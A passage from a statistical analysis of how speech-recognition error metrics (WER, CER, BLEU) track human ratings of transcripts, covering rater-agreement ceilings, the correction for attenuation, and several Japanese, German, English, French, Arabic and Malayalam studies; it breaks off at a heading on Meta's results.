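The correlations fell after the raters listened to the audio, even though hearing it should make ratings more accurate. Itoh and colleagues interviewed the raters and found an explanation in Japanese spelling. A word can appear in kanji, characters that carry meaning, or in kana, which spell out its sound. Several transcripts used kana where a Japanese reader would expect kanji. The raters found these transcripts hard to read but realised that the words were right once they heard the recording, while CER still counted the unexpected characters as errors.

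The published scores support this. Of the 240 scores raters gave after listening to the recordings, 100 were 0, meaning the text had exactly the same message as the recording. Only about 60 of the 240 scores were for texts with a CER below 20%, so at least 40 or so of the perfect scores went to texts with a CER of 20% or more. The correlation for the syllable error rate, which compares sounds instead of written characters, barely fell.

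Listening also revealed errors that raters had missed when reading. Before hearing the audio, raters gave 122 scores of 0 or 1 (easy to understand). After hearing it, they changed 11 of these to 3 or worse (errors significantly affected the meaning). Overall, 74 scores improved and 56 worsened. Raters also agreed less after listening (0.645, down from 0.765), which alone could have lowered the correlations.

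The trained model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It uses separate rates for substitutions, deletions and insertions, the longest run of consecutive errors, and whether the first and last parts of the text were right. Adding keyword errors gave the best result after listening. Including the runs of errors raised the correlation before listening only modestly, from 0.689 to 0.714. Switching from linear regression, which reached 0.559, to a random forest with the same six error rates helped much more.

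That gain may be partly an artefact. All five raters scored the same 16 texts, which account for 80 of the 240 scores. Itoh and colleagues tested the model on one sample at a time after training it on all the others. If each sample was one person's score, as their total of 240 suggests, then for a third of the tests the training data included four other people's scores for the same text. A random forest can memorise such cases much more easily than a linear formula.

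### Do the metrics follow fluency better than meaning?

The Betthupferl data give no good reason to think that WER, CER or BLEU follows ratings of either meaning or fluency more closely than the other. WER and BLEU correlate slightly better with fluency, by 0.02 and 0.03, and CER shows no difference. Williams's test, a standard way to compare two correlations that share a variable, suggests that a difference would have to reach about 0.05 to be statistically significant with 612 sentences. The threshold may be higher, because this estimate assumes that the sentences are independent, and they came from 14 stories.

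In the first round of Itoh and colleagues' study, raters read the text alone, which is closer to judging fluency. In the second, they compared it with the audio, which is closer to judging meaning. CER and BLEU matched the ratings better in the first round, by 0.09 and 0.11. The syllable error rate improved by only 0.02, so most of the difference for CER probably comes from the Japanese script, and there is little reason to expect the same difference in English or German.

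There is stronger evidence that error counts are a poor guide to an error's consequences. Ellis and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare metrics with their clinicians' labels for 278 patient utterances. The coefficient, which is based on the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.207 for WER and 0.232 for CER. Kendall's τ is usually smaller than the other coefficients. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a Pearson correlation of 0.6 would correspond to a τ of 0.41, and a τ of 0.207 to a Pearson correlation of about 0.32.

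In one example, a doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing whether their lips were swelling and their throat was closing up. The patient answered "not throat" and then described a feeling in the lips. The recogniser wrote "not so", which no longer clearly rules out a dangerous symptom. It also inserted an "I", making two errors in 17 words, a WER of 11.8%. Clinicians judged the impact significant. Another patient, asked about nausea and vomiting, said "no, no, been feeling fine actually", which the recogniser transcribed as "no no it's sitting fine actually". The WER was higher, at 33.3%, but the clinicians saw no impact.

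Ellis and colleagues removed perfect transcripts from their sample, which probably lowered all the correlations. They collected no fluency ratings, so we can't tell from their study whether WER would have correlated any better with fluency ratings on the same utterances.

### Why BLEU does worst on single sentences

As in the alarm example, an error at the edge of a sentence lowers BLEU less than one in the middle, and the spacing between errors matters too. Consider a sentence of 12 different words, about the average length in Betthupferl, in which the recogniser replaces one or two words with wrong ones:

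| Wrong words | WER | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The last | 8.3% | 0.90 |
| The sixth | 8.3% | 0.73 |
| The sixth and seventh | 16.7% | 0.63 |
| The fourth and ninth | 16.7% | 0.39 |

Two neighbouring errors spoil fewer n-grams than two errors further apart, because they mostly fall in the same ones. In the bottom row, only one of the nine four-word sequences contains no error. The difference between 0.63 and 0.39 comes only from the spacing of the errors.

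People may instead mind clustered errors more than scattered ones. Itoh and colleagues expected a run of consecutive errors to do more harm than the same number of scattered errors, because readers can often fill in a single missing word from its neighbours. In their model, the length of the longest run was among the four most important predictors of the ratings, before and after listening. If readers do mind clusters more, BLEU's scores for both sentences in the lower half of the table are wrong.

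In the clinical data, BLEU matched the clinicians' labels less closely when it counted longer runs of words. Ellis and colleagues calculated BLEU with different maximum run lengths. The absolute value of Kendall's τ with the labels was 0.218 for single words only, 0.189 for runs of up to two words, 0.149 for up to three and 0.126 for up to four. With single words only, BLEU did about as well as WER.

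The harmless nausea example shows why. Four of its six words are right, so BLEU on single words is 0.67. Two of the five word pairs match, "no no" and "fine actually", so BLEU on runs of up to two words is 0.52. Because of the two errors in the middle, no three-word run matches, and BLEU on runs of up to three or four words is zero. Even with smoothing, the sentence would score badly, although the clinicians considered the error harmless. *deltaBLEU* (2015), a study of text generation, also stopped at two-word runs because they gave better correlations on its data.

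Long runs can't be the only reason that BLEU follows human ratings less closely, because Itoh and colleagues used runs of no more than three characters and BLEU still did worse than CER. In Betthupferl, BLEU also gives perfect three-word transcripts a score of zero, which further weakens its agreement with the ratings.

These weaknesses matter less over a whole test set, where the effects of lucky and unlucky error positions tend to cancel out. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites results for translation into English in which BLEU's correlation with human scores was above 0.9 for whole systems but below 0.5 for single segments. The study also suggests that a metric may penalise bad output well but be unable to tell average output from good. BLEU's inventors designed it for whole test sets, so comparing it with sentence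 ratings tests it where it performs worst.

### How the sample moves the coefficient

Removing the best and worst transcripts from a sample can lower a correlation considerably. In the earlier example of ten transcripts, removing the two with the lowest WER and the two with the highest lowers Spearman's ρ from 0.6 to 0.2, even though the remaining six stay in the same order in both rankings.

The effect can be just as large in real data. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports that for translation from English into Kazakh, BLEU's correlation with human scores fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the researchers excluded outlying systems. Itoh and colleagues deliberately limited their range of CER, choosing half of their texts from a narrow band and none above 50%. That probably explains some of the gap between their correlation of 0.456 for CER and the 0.56 in Betthupferl, which used whole stories.

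*Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough calculation of how much range matters in speech recognition. The researchers showed clips from live American television to 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing. Each of the 70 clips had two sets of captions: the original broadcast captions, which people had probably produced in most cases, and captions from a commercial speech recogniser. Viewers scored the quality of the captions and their own understanding from 1 to 7. These two scores correlated at 0.722, almost the same as meaning and fluency in Betthupferl.

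With captions synchronised to the sound, the Pearson correlation between WER and a clip's average quality score was −0.687 for the broadcast captions and only −0.390 for the automatic ones. WER also varied less among the automatic captions, with a standard deviation of 12.7 percentage points against 18.0. If the narrower range were the only difference, a standard formula would predict the lower correlation r′ from the higher one:

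$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}},\qquad u=\frac{12.7}{18.0}\approx0.71$$

With r = 0.687, r′ is about 0.55. By this estimate, range accounts for a little under half of the gap between 0.687 and 0.390. Chance could account for the rest, because with 70 clips the 95% confidence interval around 0.390 runs from about 0.17 to 0.57, which includes 0.55.

Another result counts against range as a general explanation. Thompson and colleagues also tested NER, a caption metric in which trained evaluators grade the severity of each error. NER scores varied slightly more among the automatic captions than among the broadcast ones, but their correlation with quality was still lower (0.383 versus 0.647). The kinds of error may also matter. The broadcast captions often left out whole stretches of speech, which viewers are likely to notice and dislike, while the recogniser wrote "tick tock" for "TikTok",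 which raises WER but would confuse few people.

Sentence length also affects the correlation coefficient, because one wrong word raises WER much more in a short sentence than in a long one. A rater judging whether the meaning was preserved might give both sentences the same score. Sentence lengths in Betthupferl have a standard deviation of nearly eight words, so some of the variation in its WER reflects length rather than quality.

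Repetition in the output can have an even larger effect. Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson (2025), in *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments*, studied dysarthric speech, in which a motor disorder makes articulation difficult. They consider one transcript intelligible even though it is full of repeated sounds and has a WER of 255.56%, which would fit 23 errors against a nine-word reference. A few such transcripts could sharply reduce Pearson's r.

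A single error changes WER a lot in a short sentence. Longer passages avoid this problem, but a serious mistake among many correct words can have little effect on the score. Even with television clips of up to two minutes, WER was only weakly related to the ratings of the automatic captions.

The Betthupferl figures cover only one recogniser, Whisper large-v3, and show how well the metrics separate its better sentences from its worse ones. Adding output from much weaker systems would widen the range and probably raise the correlations, but mixing systems can also lower them. In the caption study, the average WER was 17.2% for the automatic captions and 33.8% for the broadcast ones, yet their average quality scores without delay were similar, at 5.20 and 5.09. Combining the two sets would add a large difference in WER but almost no difference in ratings.

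The type of recogniser could also affect whether the error rates follow meaning or fluency more closely. WER might follow fluency more closely for a CTC model than for Whisper, because a CTC model's misspellings raise the error rates and also lower fluency, while Whisper's output is often fluent even when it is wrong.

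## How far does disagreement between raters limit the correlation?

Part of the gap between a correlation of 0.6 and a perfect 1 comes from disagreement between raters. Two people often give the same transcript different scores, and no metric can match both. In Betthupferl, the annotators' meaning scores correlate at 0.76, so the highest correlation a metric could reach is about 0.87, the square root of 0.76. WER reaches 0.57. Researchers often treat the correlation between raters as the maximum, but that is too low, and here it would put WER at three-quarters of the maximum.

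### Where the ceiling comes from

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for mental tests, treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E. Here the true score is the average a transcript would get from an unlimited number of similar raters, and the error is the difference between that average and one person's rating. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances add up. Lewis (2018) defines the reliability of X as its squared correlation with T, which equals the share of the variance that comes from true scores:

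$$\text{Rel}(X)=\text{corr}(X,T)^2=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

Nobody can observe T, but two raters are enough to estimate the reliability. Suppose their scores are T + E<sub>1</sub> and T + E<sub>2</sub>, with independent errors of equal variance. The scores have only T in common, so their covariance is σ<sub>T</sub>². The correlation between the raters, r<sub>12</sub>, is this covariance divided by the variance of one rater's scores, which is the fraction above and therefore the reliability. A perfect metric would reproduce T, and its correlation with one rater would be √r<sub>12</sub>.

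This ceiling is higher than r<sub>12</sub> because a comparison of two raters contains two sets of errors, while a comparison of a perfect metric with one rater contains only one. The Personality Project, a website on personality research, gives an example in which students state their ages, but each first tosses a coin and adds a year for heads or subtracts one for tails. If their true ages have a standard deviation of one year, the coin adds an error of the same size, so the reliability is 0.5 and two rounds of answers would correlate at 0.5. The students' true ages, taken from the school's register of birth dates, would correlate with either round at √0.5, or about 0.71.

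For an imperfect metric M, error lowers the correlation in the same proportion:

$$r_{MX}=r_{MT}\,\sqrt{r_{12}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad r_{MT}=\frac{r_{MX}}{\sqrt{r_{12}}}$$

Charles Spearman published this correction for attenuation in 1904, as Traub recounts in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* has a short proof that errors of observation make the observed correlation smaller than the true one. Spearman's full formula also divides by the square root of the other variable's reliability, which is unnecessary here because WER is always the same for the same two texts.

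### The ceiling in Betthupferl

Blaschke and colleagues report the average correlation between pairs of annotators. They correlate each metric with one annotator at a time and average the results, so the ceiling for one rater applies. The corrected values below are absolute values.

| Rating | Agreement between annotators | Ceiling | WER, corrected | CER, corrected | BLEU, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
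| Meaning | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Fluency | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Mean of the two | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The correction raises WER's correlation with meaning by 0.08, about a fifth of the distance from 0.57 to 1. Noise looks more important when measured by variance. WER predicts 32% of the variation in one annotator's meaning scores, another 24% is noise that no metric could predict, and the remaining 44% is real differences in meaning that WER misses. Even by this measure, those differences make up nearly two-thirds of the variation WER doesn't predict.

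The bell-curve formula from the previous section converts these correlations into the share of transcript pairs that would be put in the same order. Two annotators would order about 77% of pairs the same way. A perfect metric would match one annotator's order on 84% of pairs, compared with 69% for WER.

The correction also shrinks WER's lead on the mean of the two ratings over fluency alone, from 0.04 to 0.01.

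These ceilings are estimates. Agreement on meaning varied between pairs of annotators with a standard deviation of 0.05. The corrected WER correlation would be 0.68 if agreement were 0.71 and 0.63 if it were 0.81, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact level of agreement.

### Averaging several raters

Many studies average the ratings of each transcript before they calculate a correlation. Averaging k raters leaves the true scores alone but divides the error variance by k, which gives a reliability of

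$$\text{Rel}_k=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2/k}=\frac{k\,r_{12}}{1+(k-1)\,r_{12}}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. According to Traub, Spearman and William Brown apparently found it independently, and they published it in adjacent articles in 1910. They wanted to know how reliable a whole test was when they had only the correlation between its halves, but the algebra is the same for raters. For the meaning scores in Betthupferl it gives:

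| Raters averaged | Reliability | Ceiling | Expected correlation for WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.64 |

WER is the same metric in every row, but a study with ten raters per sentence could report a stronger correlation than a study with one, even if WER performed no better. Thompson and colleagues, for example, correlated WER with the average score of each television clip, so their coefficients have a higher ceiling than those in Betthupferl.

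Some researchers estimate the limit differently. *LLMs instead of Human Judges* (2024), which tested language models as judges on 20 language tasks, takes the average correlation between a single person's responses and the aggregate of everyone's responses as the upper bound. The approach comes from neuroscience. With three raters who correlate at 0.76, this bound would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+2\times0.76}{3}}\approx0.92$$

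A perfect metric could reach 0.95 against the same three-rater average. According to the study, models may exceed its bounds because the bounds are only estimates, but with agreement this high, a very good metric would exceed the bound even without sampling error. When agreement is low, the bound is too high, because each rater's own answer is part of the average. For three raters, the bound goes from too high to too low when the correlation between raters rises above 0.25.

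### Japanese business mail again

Itoh and colleagues used the correlation between raters as the target for their trained model. The model's correlations of 0.715 before listening and 0.638 afterwards were close to the 0.765 and 0.645 between raters, so the team concluded that the model's features accurately reflected human perception.

The ceilings for single scores are actually 0.87 and 0.80. Dividing by them gives the model correlations of 0.82 and 0.79 with the true scores, so it misses about a third of the real variation in each case. That is still far better than the error rates:

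| Metric | Before listening, corrected | After listening, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CER | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| BLEU | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Syllable error rate | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Best trained model | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The correction also helps explain why the metrics did worse after listening. If the lower agreement between raters had been the only change, CER's raw correlation would have fallen from 0.456 to about 0.42. It fell to 0.368, so the lower agreement accounts for roughly two-fifths of the drop. With the correction, the syllable error rate does slightly better after listening than before, which fits the explanation that CER did worse because of Japanese spellings that sounded right.

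All these values are rough because the five raters had only 16 texts in common, so the estimate of their agreement could easily be off by 0.1. A lenient and a strict rater can correlate perfectly if they put the texts in the same order, but pooling their scores in one calculation adds the difference in strictness as noise. If Itoh and colleagues pooled the 240 scores, the true ceilings are somewhat lower than 0.87 and 0.80.

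### Rankings in English, Malayalam and Arabic

Thennal D K and colleagues had 20 people per language score four transcripts of each recording, then converted the scores into rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is based on the total of the ranks each transcript receives. With m raters, n transcripts and S as the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean,

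$$W=\frac{12\,S}{m^2\,(n^3-n)}$$

If 20 raters all rank four transcripts in the same order, the totals are 20, 40, 60 and 80. Their mean is 50, S is 2,000 and W is 1. If the raters disagree so much that every transcript gets the same total, W is 0.

W is not a correlation between raters, and with few raters it can look misleadingly high. Two people whose rankings are unrelated have a W of 0.5. When there are no ties, the average Spearman correlation between pairs of raters is

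$$\bar r=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

The two figures are close with 20 raters. The table gives this average, the resulting upper limit for one rater, and the rank correlation of CER before and after correction.

| Language | W | Average correlation between raters | Ceiling, one rater | CER, raw | CER, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Malayalam | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
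| Arabic | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.83 |

On these figures, noise explains much of the weak result for Arabic. The gap between English and Arabic shrinks from 0.28 to 0.11, and Malayalam becomes the language in which CER correlates least with human judgments. WER shows the same pattern, and its correlation for Arabic rises from 0.41 to 0.74.

The last column is correct only if each correlation compares the metric with one person's ranking. If the researchers averaged the 20 people's scores first, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a ceiling of 0.95 for Arabic. CER's corrected value would then be only 0.49, and rater disagreement would explain almost none of the gap between Arabic and English.

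Thennal D K and colleagues don't state whether they used each rater's ranking or an average across raters, but their significance tests suggest they probably used individual rankings. For English, CER's average rank correlation is 0.049 higher than WER's, with a p-value of 1.6 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. If the test used one averaged ranking for each of the 50 recordings, a p-value that small would require the differences between CER's and WER's correlations to have a standard deviation of only about 0.04. That is very unlikely, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four usually changes Spearman's ρ by 0.2. If the test used separate rankings from 20 raters, there would be 1,000 differences, and their standard deviation would be a plausible 0.22. The Arabic p-value also suggests individual rankings. Most of the gap between Arabic and English for CER is therefore probably rater noise.

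The noise has at least two possible causes. The Malayalam and English raters were all native speakers, but the Arabic group included advanced learners because the researchers couldn't find enough native speakers where they ran the survey. Raters in all three languages also had to give different scores to any two transcripts that weren't identical, even if they differed by only 0.01 for a stylistic preference. When two transcripts are about equally good, that rule turns an arbitrary choice into a difference in rank.

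### Agreement on paired choices

When people choose between two hypotheses, researchers usually report Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971. It compares the observed agreement P with the agreement P<sub>e</sub> that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

P is the share of rater pairs that made the same choice, averaged over all items. P<sub>e</sub> is calculated from how often raters chose each option overall, and it is about 0.5 when A and B are equally popular.

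In the English paired-choice data from Sharma and colleagues, the raters were unanimous on 48.1% of items, compared with 25% expected by chance. The 25% implies three raters per item, since three coin tosses all match a quarter of the time. When the raters split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees. P, the probability that two raters agree, is therefore 0.481 + 0.519/3, or 0.65, and kappa is about 0.31, which matches the reported 0.3061.

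The French data set by Bañeras Roux and colleagues has a kappa of 0.46, so two raters agreed about 73% of the time. At least seven people rated each item, and all of them agreed on 371 of the 1,000 items. If seven raters had chosen by coin toss, they would all have agreed on about 16.

Kappa leads to the same kind of ceiling as before. If choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1, and both are equally common, kappa is the correlation between two raters. A correlation of r between two such series means that they agree on a share (1 + r)/2 of the items. A perfect metric would therefore agree with one rater on at most

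$$\frac{1+\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}$$

of the items, which is 84% for the French data and 78% for the English. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a more general limit that assumes only that annotators are positively correlated in being right. Its limit is the square root of the average agreement over all pairs of annotators, counting each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. For both data sets it comes to about 88%. It is looser partly because those self-comparisons raise the average.

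Both HATS teams score metrics against the hypothesis preferred by the group of raters instead of one rater's choice. The group's preference is less noisy, so these figures are not an upper limit on how well a metric could score.

### What happens when only unanimous items remain

Sharma and colleagues evaluated metrics only on items where all the raters agreed. This removes some noise, but it also selects for easier comparisons. If 90% of the population would prefer hypothesis A in one pair and 60% would in another, three raters chosen at random would all agree about 73% of the time on the first pair and 28% of the time on the second.

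| Share preferring A | Chance that the three agree | Chance that the majority chooses B | Chance that a unanimous verdict is for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 28% | 35% | 23% |

Requiring unanimity lowers the risk of a wrong verdict on the close pair from 35% to 23%, but the close pair is also much less likely to stay in the data. Close pairs require a metric to make fine distinctions, such as whether a wrong tense is worse than a missing article.

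The French results show how far scores can rise. Bañeras Roux and colleagues report the share of items on which each metric chose the same hypothesis as the human majority, counting a tie between the hypotheses as a failure:

| Items included | Number | WER | CER | Phoneme error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 49% | 60% | 64% |
| At least 70% of raters agree | 819 | 53% | 64% | 69% |
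| All raters agree | 371 | 63% | 77% | 80% |

These figures imply that WER matched the majority on only about 41% of the 629 items without full agreement, and CER on 50%. Ties explain only part of the mismatch. With ties excluded, CER matched the majority on about 93% of the unanimous items and 67% of the others. Some of that drop comes from unreliable majorities and some from harder comparisons, but the published totals are not detailed enough to separate the two.

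Unanimity is also weaker evidence of a real difference when there are fewer raters. If two hypotheses are equally good and raters choose at random, three raters will all agree a quarter of the time, but seven will agree only once in 64 times. The English filter, which uses three raters, therefore keeps more verdicts reached by chance.

The share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If all the English pairs were equally hard, a kappa of 0.31 would mean that each rater chose the better hypothesis about 78% of the time, and only 2% of the unanimous verdicts would be wrong. At the other extreme, some pairs would be obvious to everyone and raters would choose at random on the rest. Then 18% of the unanimous verdicts would go against even a perfect metric, so its expected score would be 82%. CER scored 86%, so the truth probably lies between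 the extremes.

CER's 86% on English covers only the unanimous items, so it is not comparable with its 60% on all the French items. Its 77% on unanimous French items is not directly comparable with the English figure either, because the French filter was stricter. A score on all the items, published with the agreement between raters, would be easier to interpret.

### Assumptions behind the correction

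Karl Pearson, who developed the standard correlation coefficient, dismissed Spearman's formula in 1904 because it could produce correlations above 1. According to Traub, Spearman replied that sampling error could cause this and recommended setting such values to 1. They are most likely when agreement between raters is low or is estimated from few items. With the Arabic ceiling of 0.56, any raw correlation above 0.56 would be corrected to a value above 1.

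*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) applies a stricter rule to emotion recognition, splitting each item's annotators into two groups, estimating the ceiling from one and testing the classifier on the other. This keeps the same random errors from affecting both the ceiling and the classifier's score. If a classifier beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the paper treats this as a sign of an underestimated ceiling, leaked test data or mismatched procedures, never of superhuman performance. Speech recognition studies with two or three raters per sentence have too few to use this method well.

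Brown raised a different objection in 1910, that measurement errors are not really random. Spearman answered that his correction applied only to "accidental" errors, and that researchers who found linked errors should design a better experiment.

Betthupferl appears to contain linked errors of this kind. One annotator's meaning and fluency scores correlate at 0.73. Dividing by √(0.76 × 0.75) gives 0.97, as if meaning and fluency were almost the same quality. But that calculation assumes that an annotator's error on one scale is unrelated to their error on the other. The reported agreement on the mean of the two scores provides a check. If both scales have the same spread, that agreement should be

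$$\frac{r_{MM}+r_{FF}+2\,r'_{MF}}{2\,(1+r_{MF})}$$

Here r<sub>MM</sub> and r<sub>FF</sub> are the agreement on each scale, r<sub>MF</sub> is the correlation of 0.73, and r′<sub>MF</sub> is the correlation between one annotator's meaning scores and another's fluency scores. If errors were independent, r′<sub>MF</sub> would also be 0.73 and the formula would give 0.86. The reported 0.83 implies an r′<sub>MF</sub> of about 0.68, and correcting this lower value gives 0.90. An annotator who is too generous about a sentence's meaning therefore also tends to be generous about its fluency. The estimate is sensitive to rounding, but it suggests that meaning and fluency are more distinct than the simple correction implies. The corrected correlations for WER don't have this problem, because WER doesn't depend on an annotator's mood or attention.

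Errors that all raters share are harder to detect. If a reference transcript is wrong, raters who see only the text will mark down a correct hypothesis, and WER will also count the mismatch as an error. This raises both the agreement between raters and their correlation with WER. Instructions can have a similar effect. Thennal D K and colleagues showed their raters an example that deducts 0.1 for missing punctuation, and CER without normalisation also counts missing punctuation. This may partly explain why CER's corrected correlation for English is as high as 0.95.

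High agreement doesn't prove that raters are right. Itoh and colleagues' raters agreed more before they heard the recordings, when they knew less about what the speaker had said. They may have agreed because they shared a dislike of unusual spellings.

The theory also treats personal taste as error. In the translation trial by Zouhar and colleagues, raters differed from each other about twice as much as from their own earlier scores, so a large part of the disagreement was not carelessness. A metric trained on one person's ratings could learn that person's preferences and predict their ratings better than the ceiling allows, though it would predict other people's ratings less well.

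The derivation applies to Pearson's coefficient, while the Betthupferl figures are Spearman's ρ, but the difference is negligible under the bell-curve assumption. Converting the figures for meaning to Pearson's coefficient, correcting them and converting them back gives 0.65 for WER, the same as before. This check is only approximate because ratings on a five-point scale contain many ties.

A ceiling from one set of recordings also can't be used to correct a correlation from another. *Standard Formulation*, a guide to classical test theory, points out that reliability depends on the sample and the context of measurement. A wider range of quality, for example, raises both the agreement between raters and the metric's correlation.

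Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* summarises further cautions from the psychologist Paul Muchinsky, who warns that corrected correlations are not directly comparable with uncorrected ones, are unsuitable for significance tests, and don't improve a measure's predictive power. WER's corrected correlation of 0.65 for meaning estimates how closely WER would follow the average opinion of a very large group of similar annotators. A developer who checks WER against one colleague's ratings should still expect a correlation nearer 0.57.

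## Does character error rate match people better than word error rate?

CER agrees with people better than WER when they compare transcripts of the same recording and can see a written reference. Across unrelated sentences it has little or no advantage, and in a very large study at Meta it did much worse. These are the main results, with the signs of the correlations left out:

| Data | Measure | WER | CER |
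|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice, English | Rank correlation | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Common Voice, Malayalam | Rank correlation | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Common Voice, Arabic | Rank correlation | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| HATS, French | Unanimous choices matched | 63% | 77% |
| HATS-en, English | Unanimous choices matched | 75.5% | 86.3% |
| Meta, ratings | Pearson correlation | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Meta, choices | Pearson correlation | 0.28 | 0.13 |
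| Betthupferl, meaning | Rank correlation | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Betthupferl, fluency | Rank correlation | 0.59 | 0.56 |

### Four transcripts of one recording

Thennal D K and colleagues obtained the Common Voice results using 50 sentences per language from that public collection of recordings. Twenty people per language scored the output of four recognisers: Whisper, XLSR-53, MMS and SeamlessM4T. For each recording, the researchers used Spearman's ρ to compare the raters' ranking of the four transcripts with the metric's ranking, then averaged the correlations.

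CER's ρ is higher than WER's by 0.049 in English, 0.038 in Malayalam and 0.055 in Arabic. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking usually changes ρ by 0.2, so the English difference amounts to getting one more pair of neighbours in the right order in about every four rankings.

The researchers also correlated the raw scores with the error rates across all the recordings. The Pearson correlations were 0.53 for WER and 0.55 for CER in English, 0.35 and 0.42 in Malayalam, and 0.33 for both in Arabic. The researchers put more weight on the rankings because raters differ in how they use a scale. But those differences lower both metrics' correlations by the same proportion, which would still leave CER about 0.04 ahead in English and Arabic. Its actual leads there are 0.017 and 0.003, so CER seems to be better than WER mostly at comparing transcripts of the same recording.

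Ties may be one reason WER correlates less well with human judgments. If a metric gives two of the four transcripts the same score and orders everything else correctly, ρ is 0.95 instead of 1. One extra tie per recording could therefore account for WER's whole deficit in English, provided CER ordered those two transcripts correctly.

The very small p-value for English doesn't show that CER would also lead on other sentences, because the test covers only 50 recordings and probably counts each rater's ranking separately. If CER's lead varied between recordings with a standard deviation of 0.2, its standard error would be about 0.03, and the English lead would be less than two standard errors from zero. The evidence is stronger for the three languages combined, because their average lead of 0.047 would be nearly three standard errors from zero on the same assumption.

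### Ties in the French data

For the HATS data, ten recognisers transcribed French radio and television broadcasts. Bañeras Roux and colleagues selected 1,000 pairs of faulty transcripts, and each of 143 volunteers chose the better transcript in 50 pairs. The scoring counts a tie between the two transcripts as a failure for the metric.

One reference transcript in the data is "encore du rock". One recogniser produced "corps du rock" ("body of rock") and another produced "encore du rok". Both have one wrong word out of three, so their WER is the same. CER is 4/14 for the first and 1/14 for the second, which most readers would presumably choose.

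Someone who had only WER to go by would have to guess, and about half of the guesses would be right. Giving half credit for ties reflects this:

| Pairs | WER right / tied / wrong | CER right / tied / wrong | WER, half credit | CER, half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raters agree | 63 / 23 / 14% | 77 / 17 / 6% | 74.5% | 85.5% |
| At least 70% agree | 53 / 28 / 19% | 64 / 21 / 15% | 67% | 74.5% |
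| All pairs | 49 / 28 / 23% | 60 / 22 / 18% | 63% | 71% |

With ties broken at random, CER's lead over WER falls from 14 points to 11 on unanimous pairs and from 11 to 8 on all pairs. The strict treatment of ties produced between a fifth and a third of the gap, depending on the row. It also made WER look worse than it is. Bañeras Roux and colleagues describe WER's strict score of 49% as close to a random choice. But WER scores 63% when ties are broken at random, while random choices, which never tie, would score 50%.

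CER's finer resolution doesn't fully explain the remaining gap between the two metrics. When all the raters preferred the same transcript in a pair, WER gave the other transcript the better score 14% of the time, compared with only 6% for CER.

The French gap is probably also larger than it would be on random pairs, because the pairs were deliberately chosen from those on which metrics disagreed. Suppose CER is right on 70% of the pairs where it and WER give opposite rankings. If such pairs make up 5% of the data, CER leads by 2 points. If they make up 25%, it leads by 10 points. This kind of selection increases the better metric's lead without changing which metric is better.

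Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2026), in *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors*, tried to make edit counts ignore unimportant errors. Using a 900-reference version of HATS, they corrected each transcript until an embedding metric rated it close enough to the reference, then counted the corrections. Word corrections matched 67.9% of the unanimous human choices, compared with 62.5% for plain WER. Character corrections matched 79.4%, compared with 74.8% for CER. They chose the stopping points that worked best on the same data, which inflates both improvements. Still, the gap between words and characters hardly changed, so ignoring minor errors did not make up for counting words instead of characters. Ties may again explain part of the gap.

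### How HATS-en treats ties

Sharma and colleagues avoided the selection problem by sampling their 1,000 English pairs at random. Four recognisers had transcribed recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and 119 people made the choices. Of the 481 pairs where the choice was unanimous, CER matched it on 415 and WER on 363.

CER was right on 52 more pairs than WER, and the published p-value from McNemar's test is 9.03 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. The test uses only the pairs on which one metric was right and the other was wrong. The only split of those pairs that fits both numbers is 58 on which CER alone was right and 6 on which WER alone was right.

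Some of those 58 pairs probably have the same WER. The recordings average about seven seconds, or roughly 20 words, and the four recognisers have an average WER of about 5%. A typical transcript therefore contains about one error, and two transcripts with one error each tie.

Sharma and colleagues don't say how they handled ties. McNemar's test requires each pair to be either a success or a failure, so they couldn't have given ties half credit. They also followed the French protocol, so they probably counted ties as failures too.

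The scores can't be corrected exactly for ties without a published tie rate. If ties made up the same share of each metric's failures as on the unanimous French pairs, giving ties half credit would raise WER's score to about 83% and CER's to about 91%. CER's lead would disappear only if nearly all of WER's failures were ties and hardly any of CER's were.

### Meta's opposite result

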